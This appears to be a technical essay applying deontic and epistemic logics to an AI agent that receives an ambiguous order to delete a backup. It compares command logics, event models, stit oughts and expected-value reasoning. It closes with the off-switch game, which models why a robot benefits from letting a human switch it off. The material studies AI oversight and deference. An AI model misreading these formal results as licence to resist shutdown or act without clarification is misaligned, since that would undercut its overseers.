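The models so far describe the agent at a single moment, after the message "Delete the old backup" has arrived. They don't show how the message created the agent's doubt, or how the principal's next message could remove it. Yamada's *Acts of Commanding and Changing Obligations* treats a command as an event that turns one model into another.

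In one example, you are working in an office where the temperature has passed 30 degrees, and your boss commands you to open the window. The command doesn't change the state of the window, and you can still turn on the air conditioner or ignore the heat. But opening the window is now the only option that violates no obligation. The obligation remains even if you refuse, because if refusing cancelled a command, nobody could disobey one.

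Yamada writes [!φ]ψ for "after every successful command to bring about φ, ψ holds". This formula is true if ψ is true in the model that remains after removing every link to an ideal world where φ is false. The command changes only what is ideal.

Let *s* be a world where the principal has not yet written and the agent has deleted nothing. A standing policy forbids deleting both backups, so three outcomes are ideal relative to *s*: *v*₀, where the agent keeps both; *v*₁, where it deletes only A; and *v*₂, where it deletes only B. The command "delete A" removes the links from *s* to *v*₀ and *v*₂. Only *v*₁ is left, so O*a* is now true at *s*.

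### When a command fails to create its obligation

Yamada proves that [!φ]Oφ is valid whenever φ does not itself mention the agent's obligations or permissions. Without that restriction it can fail. Suppose *t* is the only ideal world relative to *s*, *u* is the only ideal world relative to *t*, and no world is ideal relative to *u*. Let *q* be true only at *u*. Then P*q*, "*q* is permissible", is true at *t* and false at *u*. If someone commands the agent to make P*q* true, the command removes links to worlds where P*q* was false, including the link from *t* to *u*. That link was the only thing that made *q* permissible at *t*, so P*q* is now false at *t* and OP*q* is false at *s*. The same failure might occur with the instruction "make sure you are allowed to delete A", though not with "delete A".

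The logic also assumes that commands only remove links, so no command can make an act permissible that was not permissible before. Yamada considers an apparent counterexample, a soldier who may not fire until the captain gives the order. He replies that the soldier was never forbidden to fire at the captain's command, so the ideal worlds already included one where he fires. The backup model needs the same defence, because *v*₁ is ideal before anyone has asked for a deletion. This makes P*a* true at *s*, but few principals would want an agent to think it may delete backups unprompted. We can read *v*₁ as a world where the agent deletes A because the principal ordered it, though Yamada concedes that his language cannot express that the order is the reason for the act.

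He also assumes that a suitable authority has issued every command, so the agent must settle any doubt about authority (*t* in the earlier formulas) before applying the logic.

### A second command

If the principal writes "delete A" and then "keep A", the second command removes the link to *v*₁, leaving no ideal world. Everything is then obligatory, including the deletion of B. Yamada calls this an obligational dead end. Because commands can produce it, he cannot keep axiom D.

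If neither of two commands mentions obligations, giving one after the other has the same effect as giving a single command that joins them with "and", so their order makes no difference. This fits ordinary instructions poorly, since most people would take a later "keep A" to replace an earlier "delete A", and vice versa.

Yamada's *Logical Dynamics of Commands and Obligations* improves the treatment of conflicts by giving each authority its own obligation operator and its own links. In his example, your boss orders you to attend a conference in São Paulo, and your political guru orders you to join a demonstration in Tokyo on the same day. You cannot obey both, but each authority's links still lead to some ideal world, so no unrelated duties follow. Yamada calls this a dilemma instead of a dead end. This helps an agent with two principals, but not one whose single principal gives contradictory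 orders, because both orders then act on the same links. A designer could give each message its own links, but that comes close to keeping a list of commands.

### When the agent cannot tell which command it received

Yamada's commands are unambiguous. We can represent an ambiguous command by combining his removal of links with event models, which logicians developed to describe how people learn things. *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, 2021) gives the definitions. An event model lists some events and specifies which of them each agent cannot tell apart. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to occur, and a postcondition, which describes the facts the event changes.

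For the backups we need two events. In *m*_A the principal commands the deletion of A, which makes C*a* true, and in *m*_B the principal commands the deletion of B, which makes C*b* true. Either can occur at any world. The agent reads the same text in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart.

At the start, the agent considers only *s* possible. At each outcome it knows what it has done, and each outcome is ideal relative to itself. The *product* of the starting model and the event model is a new model, which we build as follows:

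1. Its worlds are pairs of an old world and an event, such as (*s*, *m*_A), provided that the old world satisfies the event's precondition.
2. At (*x*, *e*) the agent considers (*y*, *f*) possible if it considered *y* possible at *x* and cannot tell *f* from *e*.
3. The pair (*y*, *e*) is ideal relative to (*s*, *e*) if *y* was ideal relative to *s* and *y* satisfies what *e* commands. The outcomes keep their old links.

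Step 3 uses a local form of Yamada's rule, which he mentions in a footnote. This form cuts only the links that start where the command is given. Grossi and colleagues use a different step 3, which derives a ranking of the worlds from a fixed set of norms.

| World in the product | What the agent considers possible there | What is ideal there | World in the backup model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*s*, *m*_A) | (*s*, *m*_A) and (*s*, *m*_B) | (*v*₁, *m*_A) | *w*₁ |
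| (*s*, *m*_B) | (*s*, *m*_A) and (*s*, *m*_B) | (*v*₂, *m*_B) | *w*₂ |
| (*v*₁, *m*_A) or (*v*₁, *m*_B) | both of these pairs | the same pair | *v*₁ |
| (*v*₂, *m*_A) or (*v*₂, *m*_B) | both of these pairs | the same pair | *v*₂ |

The table omits the two pairs containing *v*₀, because no arrows from the other worlds lead to them. The two pairs in the third row agree on *a* and *b* and have matching arrows, so every formula built from *a*, *b*, B and O has the same value at both, and we can merge them. The same is true of the fourth row. What remains is exactly the four-world backup model. (With C in the language, the pairs have to stay separate. An agent that has deleted A then still doesn't know whether A was the backup it was told to delete.)

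The same method can represent other doubts. If the agent thinks the message may be only a draft, we add an event *n* that contains no command. All three outcomes are still ideal relative to (*s*, *n*), so neither O*a* nor O*b* is true there, and B(O*a* ∨ O*b*) becomes false.

Event models are also useful when agents see different things. In an example from Grossi and colleagues, Fumio and Chiyo must bet correctly on a coin under a cup. Chiyo lifts the cup, looks, and uses sleight of hand to make sure the coin shows heads. Fumio sees her look but cannot tell whether she turned the coin. Chiyo now ought to bet on heads, while Fumio has no such obligation and does not know that Chiyo does. An agent is in Fumio's position if it sees the principal tell another agent which backup to delete but does not learn which one.

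### The principal answers "A"

The agent asks which backup the principal meant, and the principal answers "A". We can represent the answer as an event whose precondition is C*a*, the claim that the principal commanded the deletion of A. Taking the product again removes every world where C*a* is false. The agent now considers only the successor of *w*₁ possible, and the only world that is ideal relative to that successor is the one where the agent deletes A and keeps B. So BO*a*, BO¬*b* and BP*a* are all true.

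Treating the answer as a second command, "delete A", would be a mistake. A command removes links but rules out no worlds, so the agent would still consider *w*₂ possible. The only ideal world relative to *w*₂ is *v*₂, where *a* is false, so the command would remove the link from *w*₂ to *v*₂ and leave *w*₂ with no ideal worlds. The agent would then believe that it ought to delete A (BO*a*), but only because everything would be obligatory at *w*₂. It would not believe that it may delete A (BP*a*), because nothing would be permissible there.

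The answer could also reflect a change of mind. If the principal first meant B and now wants A gone, the principal is withdrawing one command and issuing another. The agent often cannot tell this from a clarification. If it has deleted nothing yet, it should delete A in either case. If it has already deleted B, the difference determines whether it misread the original order or carried it out correctly.

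Clarification causes more trouble when the agent was convinced of the wrong reading. If it considered only *w*₂ possible, the answer "A" removes that world, and an agent that considers no world possible believes every statement. Grossi and colleagues avoid this because their agents have knowledge, which is always true. A designer who works with belief has to keep the less plausible worlds, ranked by plausibility, so that the agent can fall back on them.

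### Withdrawing an instruction

Suppose the principal writes "Never mind about deleting A". If "delete A" removed links, the withdrawal should presumably restore them, but the model does not record which links a particular command removed. Two histories that begin at *s* show the problem:

- The principal says only "delete A". This leaves just *v*₁ ideal.
- The principal says "delete A" and then "keep B". This also leaves just *v*₁ ideal, since the agent keeps B there.

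Now the principal withdraws "delete A". In the history with one command, *v*₀, *v*₁ and *v*₂ should all be ideal again. In the history with two, *v*₂ should stay excluded because "keep B" is still in force. But both histories had produced the same model before the withdrawal, so no operation that uses only the model can give the right result in both cases.

Adding links is not technically difficult. Yamada mentions a logic of changing policies, by Pucella and Weissman, that can add permitted transitions as well as delete them, but somebody still has to specify which transitions to add. Yamada's 2010 lecture slides, *Scorekeeping and Dynamic Logics of Speech Acts*, list logics for other speech acts, including withdrawals, but the withdrawals in his outline are of assertions and concessions.

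A list of commands solves the problem because it distinguishes the two histories. The agent records each command as an entry, strikes out the entry if the principal withdraws the command, and works out the ideal worlds from the remaining entries. The neighbourhood semantics for C already supplies such a list at each world. The agent can also date the entries and apply a rule that a later command replaces any earlier one it contradicts.

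Recomputing also handles permission better. Suppose one of the fixed norms is "delete no backup without an order". Before the message, this norm makes O¬*a* true. When C*a* enters the list, O*a* replaces the ban on deleting A, without implying that deleting A was permissible before the command. When the principal withdraws the command, the ban returns.

Grossi and colleagues similarly keep an agent's norms fixed while the facts change. In one of their examples, Driss has promised to be at a party on time, and on the way he sees a car accident. Under his norms, the best world is one with no accident and a kept promise, and saving the injured is better than ignoring them. Before the accident he ought to keep his promise, and afterwards he ought to save the people in the car, although nobody has released him from the promise.

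Yamada's method can translate every formula about commands into one without them, using equivalences such as [!φ]Oψ ↔ O(φ → [!φ]ψ). This is a technical advantage because a theorem prover for the ordinary logic of obligation can then handle the translated formulas. Recomputing can have the same advantage, since Grossi and colleagues provide similar equivalences for their own logic.

A list does require the designer to make more decisions. "Never mind about A" withdraws C*a* and adds nothing, while "don't delete A" adds C¬*a*, and the results differ if someone else later orders the deletion. If the principal orders the agent to archive A and then delete it, withdrawing the archiving should probably suspend the deletion too, although the record may hold two separate entries. A withdrawal can also be ambiguous. If the principal has asked the agent to delete A and to email a report, and then writes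 "cancel that", the agent needs an event model with two withdrawals that it cannot tell apart. It then believes that one of the commands is still in force but doesn't know which.

### Commands the agent never received

A principal may send "delete A" to an agent whose mail filter discards it. The list of commands the principal sent then differs from the list the agent received. Pacuit and colleagues model such cases with histories, which are sequences of events. The global history contains everything that has happened, while an agent's local history contains only the events it observed, with a clock tick in place of each event it missed. The agent knows whatever is true in every global history that fits its local one. The agent with the mail filter cannot distinguish the history in which the principal wrote from the one in which nobody did.

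A *protocol* fixes which histories are possible, and so determines what an agent can learn from a message. In the example of the physician Uma and her sick neighbour Sam, Sam's daughter Ann tells Uma that he is ill. Uma can infer that this is true only because the protocol contains no history in which Ann says it falsely. Similarly, an agent cannot learn what its principal wants from messages that anyone could forge.

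Pacuit and colleagues make Uma's obligation depend on her knowledge because nobody can reasonably expect a person to respond to a problem she doesn't know about. When she is unaware of a problem, someone else ought to tell her. For example, a nurse who knows that a patient is allergic to the drug Uma is about to inject ought to warn her. Information can also cancel an obligation, as when Uma hears about the allergy and is no longer obliged to give the drug.

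One objection to this view is that an agent could avoid all its obligations by never reading its messages. Pacuit and colleagues partly answer it with the example of a hospital where a patient is having a heart attack. The hospital cannot plead ignorance because it has a duty to be aware of its patients' condition at all times. An agent could likewise have a duty to check its inbox, and it would know about this duty from the start.

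People who think Uma has the obligation but is excused by her ignorance can point out that Ann would say Uma ought to come because Sam is ill, as if the reason had existed before Ann spoke. Similarly, an agent that finds a week-old order in its mail filter would report that it should have deleted A last week, and it would not be to blame for the delay.

Doubt about the content of an order is an even greater problem for the view that obligations depend on knowledge. If no obligation exists until the agent believes in it, then O*a* implies BO*a* at every world. The agent with the ambiguous message believes neither O*a* nor O*b*, so it would have neither obligation. By axiom 5 it believes that it lacks both beliefs, so it would conclude that it has neither obligation. It might still have a duty to find out more, but its question could not be "Which of these two do I have to do?" To represent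 doubt about instructions, a logic must allow O*a* to be true without the agent knowing it.

What the agent knows still matters for blame and for choosing what to do, which is the role of the subjective ought. The designer also has to decide which events take effect when sent and which when received. Suppose that at nine the principal orders the agent to delete A, at ten the principal withdraws the order, and at eleven the agent reads only the first message. The order is no longer in force, but as far as the agent knows, it ought to delete A. Pacuit and colleagues use the term *default obligation* for an obligation that holds as far as the agent knows. An agent that checks for later messages before every deletion would usually avoid acting on a withdrawn order.

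### Messages about messages

Clarifications and withdrawals are messages about other messages, and a logic that lets messages describe one another can produce paradoxes. *Knowledge and Communication* (Davis, 2005) presents a theory in which speakers can tell hearers anything they know to be true, including what people know and what they have told each other. Davis proves the theory consistent, at least if time passes in discrete steps from a starting point, and examines two arguments that seem to refute it.

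In the "misled" paradox, a message has misled its hearer if it was true when the speaker began and false when the speaker finished. The rain stops while Ann is telling Bob that it is raining. She then tells him, "I have just misled you," which is true when she begins. If this new message has misled him, it is still true when she finishes, so it has not misled him. If it has not misled him, it has become false, so it has misled him.

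Davis avoids the contradiction by denying that a message has just one content. If both people know that it is ten o'clock, then in saying "it is raining" Ann also tells Bob "it is raining and it is ten o'clock", which is false a moment later. Every message then misleads its hearer about something. Instructions can produce a similar puzzle. "Disregard all my instructions, including this one" cancels itself if it is in force, but if it is not in force, nothing has cancelled it. A program can avoid this by letting a withdrawal cancel only entries already on the list.

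The other paradox is the unexpected hanging. A judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged at noon on one of the next 30 days, and that he will not know that morning that it is the day. The prisoner reasons that it cannot be day 30, because he would know by then. That rules out day 29 too, and so on back to day 1. He concludes that he cannot be hanged at all, but he is hanged on day 17. A principal who announced a surprise inspection of the backups would put an agent in the same position.

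In Davis's theory, a message can describe only how things stand when the speaker begins, and it cannot distinguish what will happen from what could happen. The judge's statement therefore has to mean that the prisoner will be surprised whatever the judge says next. If the judge knows the day, the statement is false, because the judge could name the day. If the judge does not know the day, the statement may be true, but the judge does not know that it is. Either way, the judge cannot make the announcement. Davis claims only that this keeps the theory consistent, not that it solves the philosophical problem.

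The original theory has an axiom that any property expressible in its language can be the content of a message. Davis found that this axiom is too strong when the theory also covers requests and commitments, and limited it to properties that do not involve them. This is the restriction that matters most for instructions, because "It was A that I asked you to delete" describes a request, and the limited axiom no longer guarantees that a principal can say it.

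Event models can include that answer without risking a paradox, because the designer has to write each event's precondition before the event model exists, so no precondition can refer to the model it belongs to. But the agent can handle only the messages for which a person or program has supplied an event.

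## Deciding what to do while the instruction is uncertain

Until the principal clarifies which backup to delete, the agent has to choose what to do, even if it only waits. It believes O(*a* ∨ *b*), which follows from O*a* ∨ O*b* by inheritance. But deleting A, deleting B and deleting both would all make *a* ∨ *b* true. To compare these acts with each other and with asking the principal, the agent needs to know how likely each reading is and how good each outcome would be.

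Suppose the agent thinks the principal meant backup A with probability 0.6 and backup B with probability 0.4. Deleting the right backup is worth 10. Deleting the wrong one is worth −100, because nobody can restore it, so deleting both is worth −90. Asking first and then deleting the right one is worth 8, because the interruption and delay subtract 2. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value of an act is the average of its values under the two readings, weighted by their probabilities. Deleting A therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34.

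| Act | Value if the principal meant A | Value if the principal meant B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A | 10 | −100 | −34 |
| Delete B | −100 | 10 | −56 |
| Delete both | −90 | −90 | −90 |
| Ask first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is the best option, and doing nothing is better than any act that makes *a* ∨ *b* true right away. So the agent should keep *a* ∨ *b* false for now, even though it correctly believes O(*a* ∨ *b*).

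If *p* is the probability that the principal meant A, deleting A has an expected value of 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 100. This exceeds 8, the value of asking, only when *p* is above 108/110, about 0.982. An agent that treats any probability above 0.9 as settled would delete A at *p* = 0.95, even though deleting is then worth only 4.5.

Ranking the outcomes is not enough to find this threshold. Suppose deleting the wrong backup were worth −20, and deleting both −10. The outcomes would stay in the same order, but at *p* = 0.95 deleting A would be worth 8.5, which is better than asking. Standard deontic logic contains even less information than a ranking, because it only separates the ideal worlds from the rest.

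The value of asking also depends on how reliably the principal answers. If the principal names the wrong backup with probability *e* and the agent obeys, asking is worth 8 − 110*e*, which is worse than doing nothing once *e* is above about 0.073.

### Why the command must say what to leave alone

Deleting both backups fulfils the order whether it was "delete A" or "delete B". An agent that tried to maximise its chance of fulfilling the order would therefore delete both, even though this would certainly destroy a backup that the principal wanted to keep.

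The ideal worlds of the backup model exclude deleting both backups, because the agent keeps B at *v*₁ and A at *v*₂. But the bridge from commands to obligations turns C*a* into O*a* and adds nothing about B. Someone has to add the requirement to keep the other backup, either by recording the command as C(*a* ∧ ¬*b*) or through a standing policy such as "delete no backup except the one the principal means". This policy forbids deleting B at *w*₁ and deleting A at *w*₂, so deleting both violates it on either reading. The numbers in the table give the right result only because they include the loss of the other backup. If the designer had scored only the deletion that the principal ordered, deleting both would have scored 10 on either reading and ranked highest.

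### The miners

The backup example resembles a well-known puzzle in *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010). Kolodny and MacFarlane take it from Derek Parfit, who credits it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, and blocking the wrong one drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, one miner drowns, whichever shaft they are in.

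If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking A saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. So the rescuers ought to block neither. Yet the opposite seems to follow from three harmless premises:

1. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
2. If the miners are in B, we ought to block B.
3. The miners are in A or in B.
4. Therefore, either we ought to block A or we ought to block B.

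The agent with the backups can make the same argument. If the principal meant A, the agent ought to delete A, and if the principal meant B, it ought to delete B. So it ought to delete one of them, but it also ought to ask before deleting anything.

#### Two senses of "ought"

The simplest solution is to distinguish the objective ought, which concerns what would be best given all the facts, from the subjective ought, which concerns what is best given what the agent knows. The premises and line 4 use the objective ought, while "we ought to block neither" uses the subjective ought, based on what the rescuers know, so they can all be true. In the backup example, O is the objective ought, so O*a* ∨ O*b* is compatible with a subjective ought to ask.

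Kolodny and MacFarlane think this misdescribes how people use the word. Suppose a rescuer says, "I ought to leave both shafts open," and someone who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser seems to disagree with the rescuer, but if the two were using different senses of "ought", they would not actually be disagreeing.

They add that two senses of "ought" would not be enough. Another adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will flow, and can see that blocking A is now the only way to guarantee that nine survive. This adviser also says, "No, you ought to block shaft A." Blocking A is neither the best act given all the facts nor the best given what the rescuer knows. The backup agent could receive similar advice from a colleague who can't tell which backup the principal meant but knows that the principal is unreachable. The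 colleague would tell the agent to leave both backups alone without asking, whereas the agent ought to ask given its own information and ought to delete one backup given all the facts.

#### Giving up an inference rule

Kolodny and MacFarlane instead evaluate "ought" relative to an information state, the set of worlds that might be actual given what is known. "We ought to φ" is true if φ holds at the worlds that are as ideal as possible given that information. A world where both shafts stay open can be among the most ideal while people don't know where the miners are, and stop being so once they learn that the miners are in A.

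On their account, an "if" clause narrows the information state. "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true because blocking A is best once we keep only the worlds where the miners are in A. But if the miners are in A and the rescuers don't know it, "we ought to block A" is false relative to what the rescuers know. The conditional and its "if" part are then true while its "then" part is false, which violates modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer ψ from "if φ, then ψ" and φ.

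They also consider moving "ought" outside the conditional, as in "it ought to be that, if the miners are in A, we block A". This makes the original argument invalid. However, if every ideal world is compatible with what we know, the miners are in A or B at every ideal world, so we block one shaft at every ideal world. It follows that we ought to block one shaft, which is still the wrong answer.

Few people would give up modus ponens over one puzzle, so Kolodny and MacFarlane cite an older counterexample by Vann McGee. Before the 1980 US presidential election, it was true that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. It was also true that a Republican would win. But it was false that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter, the Democrat, was far more likely to beat Anderson than to lose to him.

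#### Whether the rule really fails

In *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, Willer argues that the puzzle can be solved without rejecting modus ponens. In *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, Charlow reports a fairly broad consensus that a suitable account of logical consequence avoids the challenge, but he then presents a new counterexample.

One such account calls an argument valid when anyone whose information supports the premises also has information that supports the conclusion. Modus ponens is valid on this account, because information that supports "the miners are in A" excludes B and so supports blocking A. Reasoning by cases fails because information can support "A or B" without supporting either one, just as the backup agent can believe O*a* ∨ O*b* without believing either disjunct.

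Dowell defends the usual possible-worlds semantics, in which context supplies the standard that ranks the worlds. If the standard is "choose the act that can be expected to save the most lives, given our evidence", blocking neither shaft ranks highest. If the standard is to save as many miners as possible given where they are, blocking their shaft ranks highest. Dowell also describes a rival semantics by Cariani, Magdalena Kaufmann and Stefan Kaufmann that ranks acts by what they guarantee. This amounts to the maximin rule, which chooses the act with the best worst case. Maximin gives the right answer in the original puzzle, but still recommends blocking neither shaft when there is a 99.99 percent chance that the miners are in A. In the backup example, maximin recommends asking at every probability below 1. At 0.9999, deleting A has an expected value of about 9.99, so asking gives up almost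 2 in expected value to avoid a tiny risk.

Dowell raises a different problem for accounts on which both answers are true, each in its own sense. Some consequentialists hold that morality requires whatever would in fact be best, and others that it requires what is best on the evidence. They seem to disagree about the miners. But if each side can accept the other's sentence as the other means it, it is hard to say what they disagree about.

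In *Miners and modals*, Boylan constructs versions of the puzzle in which "should" expresses expectation, argues that conservative solutions fail for them, and proposes a probabilistic account. In *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, Caso (2026) takes up Kolodny and MacFarlane's demand for a semantics on which "ought" depends on information and modus ponens fails.

A designer can avoid the contradiction and keep modus ponens, without settling what "ought" means in English, by using separate operators for the objective and subjective oughts. The case of the well-informed colleague shows that each subjective ought also needs a label for whose information it uses. The designer also has to prevent the agent from *acting* on reasoning by cases. A rule such as "if the principal meant A, delete A" should trigger a deletion only when the agent is sufficiently sure that the principal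 meant A.

### Seeing to it that

Stit logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", can define these oughts exactly. Its models consist of moments in time, each with several possible futures branching from it. A history is one complete course of events. At each moment, an agent's available acts divide the histories through that moment into groups, and choosing an act means choosing a group. The agent sees to it that φ if φ is true on every history in the group it chooses.

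The philosopher John Horty added a value for each history. In the simplest version, one act dominates another if each of its possible outcomes is at least as good as each possible outcome of the other act, but not vice versa. An act is optimal if no alternative dominates it. An agent ought to see to it that φ if φ is true on every history of every optimal act.

This definition gives unwanted results when we add knowledge. In Horty's three puzzles, someone has placed a coin under cover, heads or tails up, and an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen present them with these payoffs in euros:

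| Correct bet | Wrong bet | Refraining | Unwanted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | The agent knows that it ought to bet |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | The agent does not know that it ought to refrain |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | The agent knows that it ought to win, but cannot knowingly win |

When refraining pays 5, the only optimal act is to bet on the side the coin shows. Whichever side that is, the agent ought to bet, so it knows that it ought to bet, even though it might win nothing. When refraining pays 10, it is as good as a correct bet and carries no risk, but the definition doesn't require the agent to refrain because a correct bet is also optimal. When refraining pays nothing, the agent is like someone who knows that they ought to delete the right backup but has no idea which one it is.

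#### Action types

Horty's solution uses action types, which *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) added to stit logic. A type is a kind of act, such as betting on heads, and a token is one performance of it. Betting on heads wins at one moment and loses at another, but it is the same type at both. An agent that cannot tell the two moments apart can choose the type "bet on heads", but it has no type "bet correctly" to choose. A new operator expresses what an agent *knowingly* sees to.

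Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept that this solves the puzzles but object to two of its consequences. Knowledge now depends only on the moment, not on what the agent does there, so an agent cannot know which act it is performing. The same types must also be available at moments the agent cannot tell apart, a condition they argue would require infinitely many axioms to express in the logic.

#### Comparing acts across everything the agent considers possible

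*Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) keeps Horty's ought as the *objective* ought and adds a *subjective* one. The subjective ought depends on what each act would lead to at every moment the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. An act dominates another only if it does at least as well at all these moments and the reverse is not true. The agent subjectively ought to see to it that φ if every undominated act results in φ at every one of these moments.

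If refraining pays 5, no option dominates another, so the agent has no subjective obligation either to bet or to refrain. If refraining pays 10, it dominates both bets, so the agent ought to refrain. If refraining pays nothing, neither bet guarantees a win, so the agent has no subjective obligation to win.

In the backup example, asking dominates deleting both (8 against −90) and doing nothing (8 against 0). It doesn't dominate deleting A, because deleting A is worth 10 if the principal meant A, and the same goes for deleting B. So the agent subjectively ought to avoid deleting both and doing nothing, but it isn't subjectively obliged to ask. If asking had no drawback, it would be worth 10 on both readings, so it would dominate every other act and become obligatory. If asking is worth even slightly less than 10, the obligation disappears, no matter how disastrous a wrong deletion would be,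 because dominance doesn't depend on probabilities or the size of losses.

#### The doxastic ought

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* fills this gap with a *doxastic* ought, which depends on the agent's probabilities. An agent doxastically ought to see to it that φ if φ results from every act with the highest expected value, again at all the moments the agent cannot tell apart. (The subjective and the doxastic ought are both subjective in the broad sense, since both depend on the agent's information.)

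The paper's example comes from the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is safe only for a patient with an empty stomach, and a mistake in the patient's chart hides a recent meal. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. Objectively, she ought to have withheld it. Neither act dominates the other, so she had no subjective obligation in the narrow sense. But she thought it very likely that the patient had not eaten, so she doxastically ought to have given it. The paper treats this as a good reason to excuse her.

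| | Objective ought | Subjective ought | Doxastic ought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts that count as best | Those undominated given the facts | Those undominated across everything the agent considers possible | Those with the highest expected value |
| Inheritance, aggregation, necessitation | yes | yes | yes |
| Axiom D | yes | yes | yes |
| "Ought" implies | can | can knowingly | can knowingly |
| Does the agent always know what it ought to do in this sense? | no | yes | yes |
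| Result for the backups, if the principal meant A | Delete A and keep B | Avoid deleting both and avoid doing nothing | Ask |

All three operators obey axiom K and necessitation, so they keep inheritance, aggregation and replacement of equivalents. They also obey axiom D, because "ought" implies "can" for each of them and no agent can see to it that a contradiction is true. Because of inheritance, Ross's inference is still valid for each operator. If the agent doxastically ought to ask, it also doxastically ought to ask or delete B, and a planner that received only this weaker statement could satisfy it by deleting B.

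But no closure rule lets us derive one kind of ought from another. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca find that neither of their two oughts implies the other, and the later paper finds that the doxastic ought neither implies nor follows from either of them. The agent can therefore believe that it objectively ought to delete A or B even though it doxastically ought to delete neither for now.

In this logic, the agent knows which act it performs, and the expected value of each act uses probabilities conditional on that knowledge, so the agent's own choice can count as evidence about the facts. In one variation of the hospital case, the anaesthetist subjectively ought to give the anaesthetic but doxastically ought to withhold it, because her probabilities link the worse act to better circumstances. An agent that trusts its own judgement could make a similar mistake with the backups. If it thinks "whenever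 I delete A without asking, the principal almost certainly meant A", it will judge that deleting A is safe. Designers should make the agent use the probability based on the message and other evidence, without counting the deletion itself as evidence.

### Deontic Action Model Logic

The expected-value approach can also use event models like those for the principal's messages. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, introduces Deontic Action Model Logic, or DAML, in which an *action model* lists the acts available to an agent at a decision point. Each world *w* has a desirability *f*(*w*), which is a natural number. For each act, the logic takes the worlds that the agent would consider possible after it and averages their desirability:

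expected value = the sum of *f*(*w*) over these worlds, divided by the number of these worlds.

The formula O(*α* | φ), slightly simplified here, means that the agent ought to perform act *α* on the assumption that φ. It is true if the agent can perform *α*, φ holds afterwards, and no other listed act has a higher expected value.

In Cignarale's treatment of the miners, a world specifies which shaft they are in and how many survive. Blocking shaft A leaves two possible worlds, one where the miners were in A and ten survive, and one where they were in B and none do, for an average of five survivors. Blocking B also gives an average of five, and blocking neither gives nine. The agent therefore ought to block neither, and this result requires no change to modus ponens.

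To apply DAML to the backups, we add 100 to every value, because desirability cannot be negative. Deleting only A then averages 55, as does deleting only B. Deleting both averages 10, asking 108 and doing nothing 100, so the agent ought to ask. The form of O is useful here because it attaches the obligation to one act from a list, and "delete A or delete B" is not on the list. O(*α* | *a*) still implies O(*α* | *a* ∨ *b*), but this is harmless, because a planner that receives the formula also receives the act *α*.

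Another of Cignarale's examples shows how one agent's knowledge affects another's obligations. Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. One drug never works on people with a certain allergy but almost always works on everyone else. The other works 40 percent of the time for everyone. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so the first drug's chance of working averages about 50 percent, and she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy, so she ought to tell Alice. Similarly, a colleague who knows which backup the principal calls "the old one" ought to tell the agent.

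The example also shows the logic's main limitation, which is that every world counts equally. Alice's average of 50 gives the allergy a 50 percent chance, although most allergies are much rarer. With the backups, under this logic, the agent ought to ask even if it is 99 percent sure that the principal meant A, although deleting A then has an expected value of 8.9 and asking only 8. Cignarale leaves probabilities to future work, but a designer can imitate them by copying worlds. Three copies of the world where the principal meant A and two of the world where the principal meant B give A a weight of 0.6. Deleting A then averages 66, or −34 after subtracting the added 100.

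But that trick shows that merging duplicate worlds, as we did in the backup example, is no longer safe. In DAML, merging them changes the average and may therefore change the agent's obligations.

The logic has smaller gaps as well. All agents have the same desirability values, they never act at the same time, and the logic does not yet have operators for permission or prohibition. If two acts tie for the highest value, the agent ought to perform each of them. Cignarale also claims to prove that the axioms are sound and complete, but the printed axiom for negation cannot be right. It makes O(*α* | ¬φ) equivalent to "the agent can perform *α*, and O(*α* | φ) is false". In the miners example, blocking A is possible and O(*block A* | φ) is false for every φ, so the axiom implies that the agent ought to block A given a contradiction. The axiom omits the condition that *α* has the highest expected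 value, and restoring that condition fixes it.

### The off-switch game

So far the value of asking, 8, has been an assumption. The off-switch game shows where such a value comes from. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2017. A robot is considering an act but does not know *U*, which measures how much a human would like the result. It can perform the act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The game represents the robot's doubt as a probability distribution over *U* and has no operator for commands or obligations.

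The argument for waiting is short:

1. Performing the act immediately is worth the expected value of *U*.
2. Switching itself off is worth 0.
3. If the robot waits, a human who knows *U* allows the act when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The robot therefore gets *U* or 0, whichever is larger.
4. The larger of *U* and 0 is never less than *U* and never less than 0. So waiting is at least as good as either alternative.

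Let *G* be the expected gain from the cases where *U* is positive, and *L* the expected loss from the cases where *U* is negative. Acting immediately is worth *G* − *L*, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth *G*. Waiting therefore beats the better of the other two options by *G* or *L*, whichever is smaller. This advantage is positive exactly when the robot thinks the act might be good but might also be bad.

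Suppose the backup agent proposes to delete A. Then *G* is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and *L* is 0.4 × 100 = 40, so waiting for approval is worth 6, while deleting A immediately is worth 6 − 40 = −34. If interrupting the principal reduces the value by 2, waiting is worth 4. Asking "which backup did you mean?" is worth 10 − 2 = 8, because the answer lets the agent finish the job on either reading, while a "no" to "may I delete A?" only stops the agent.

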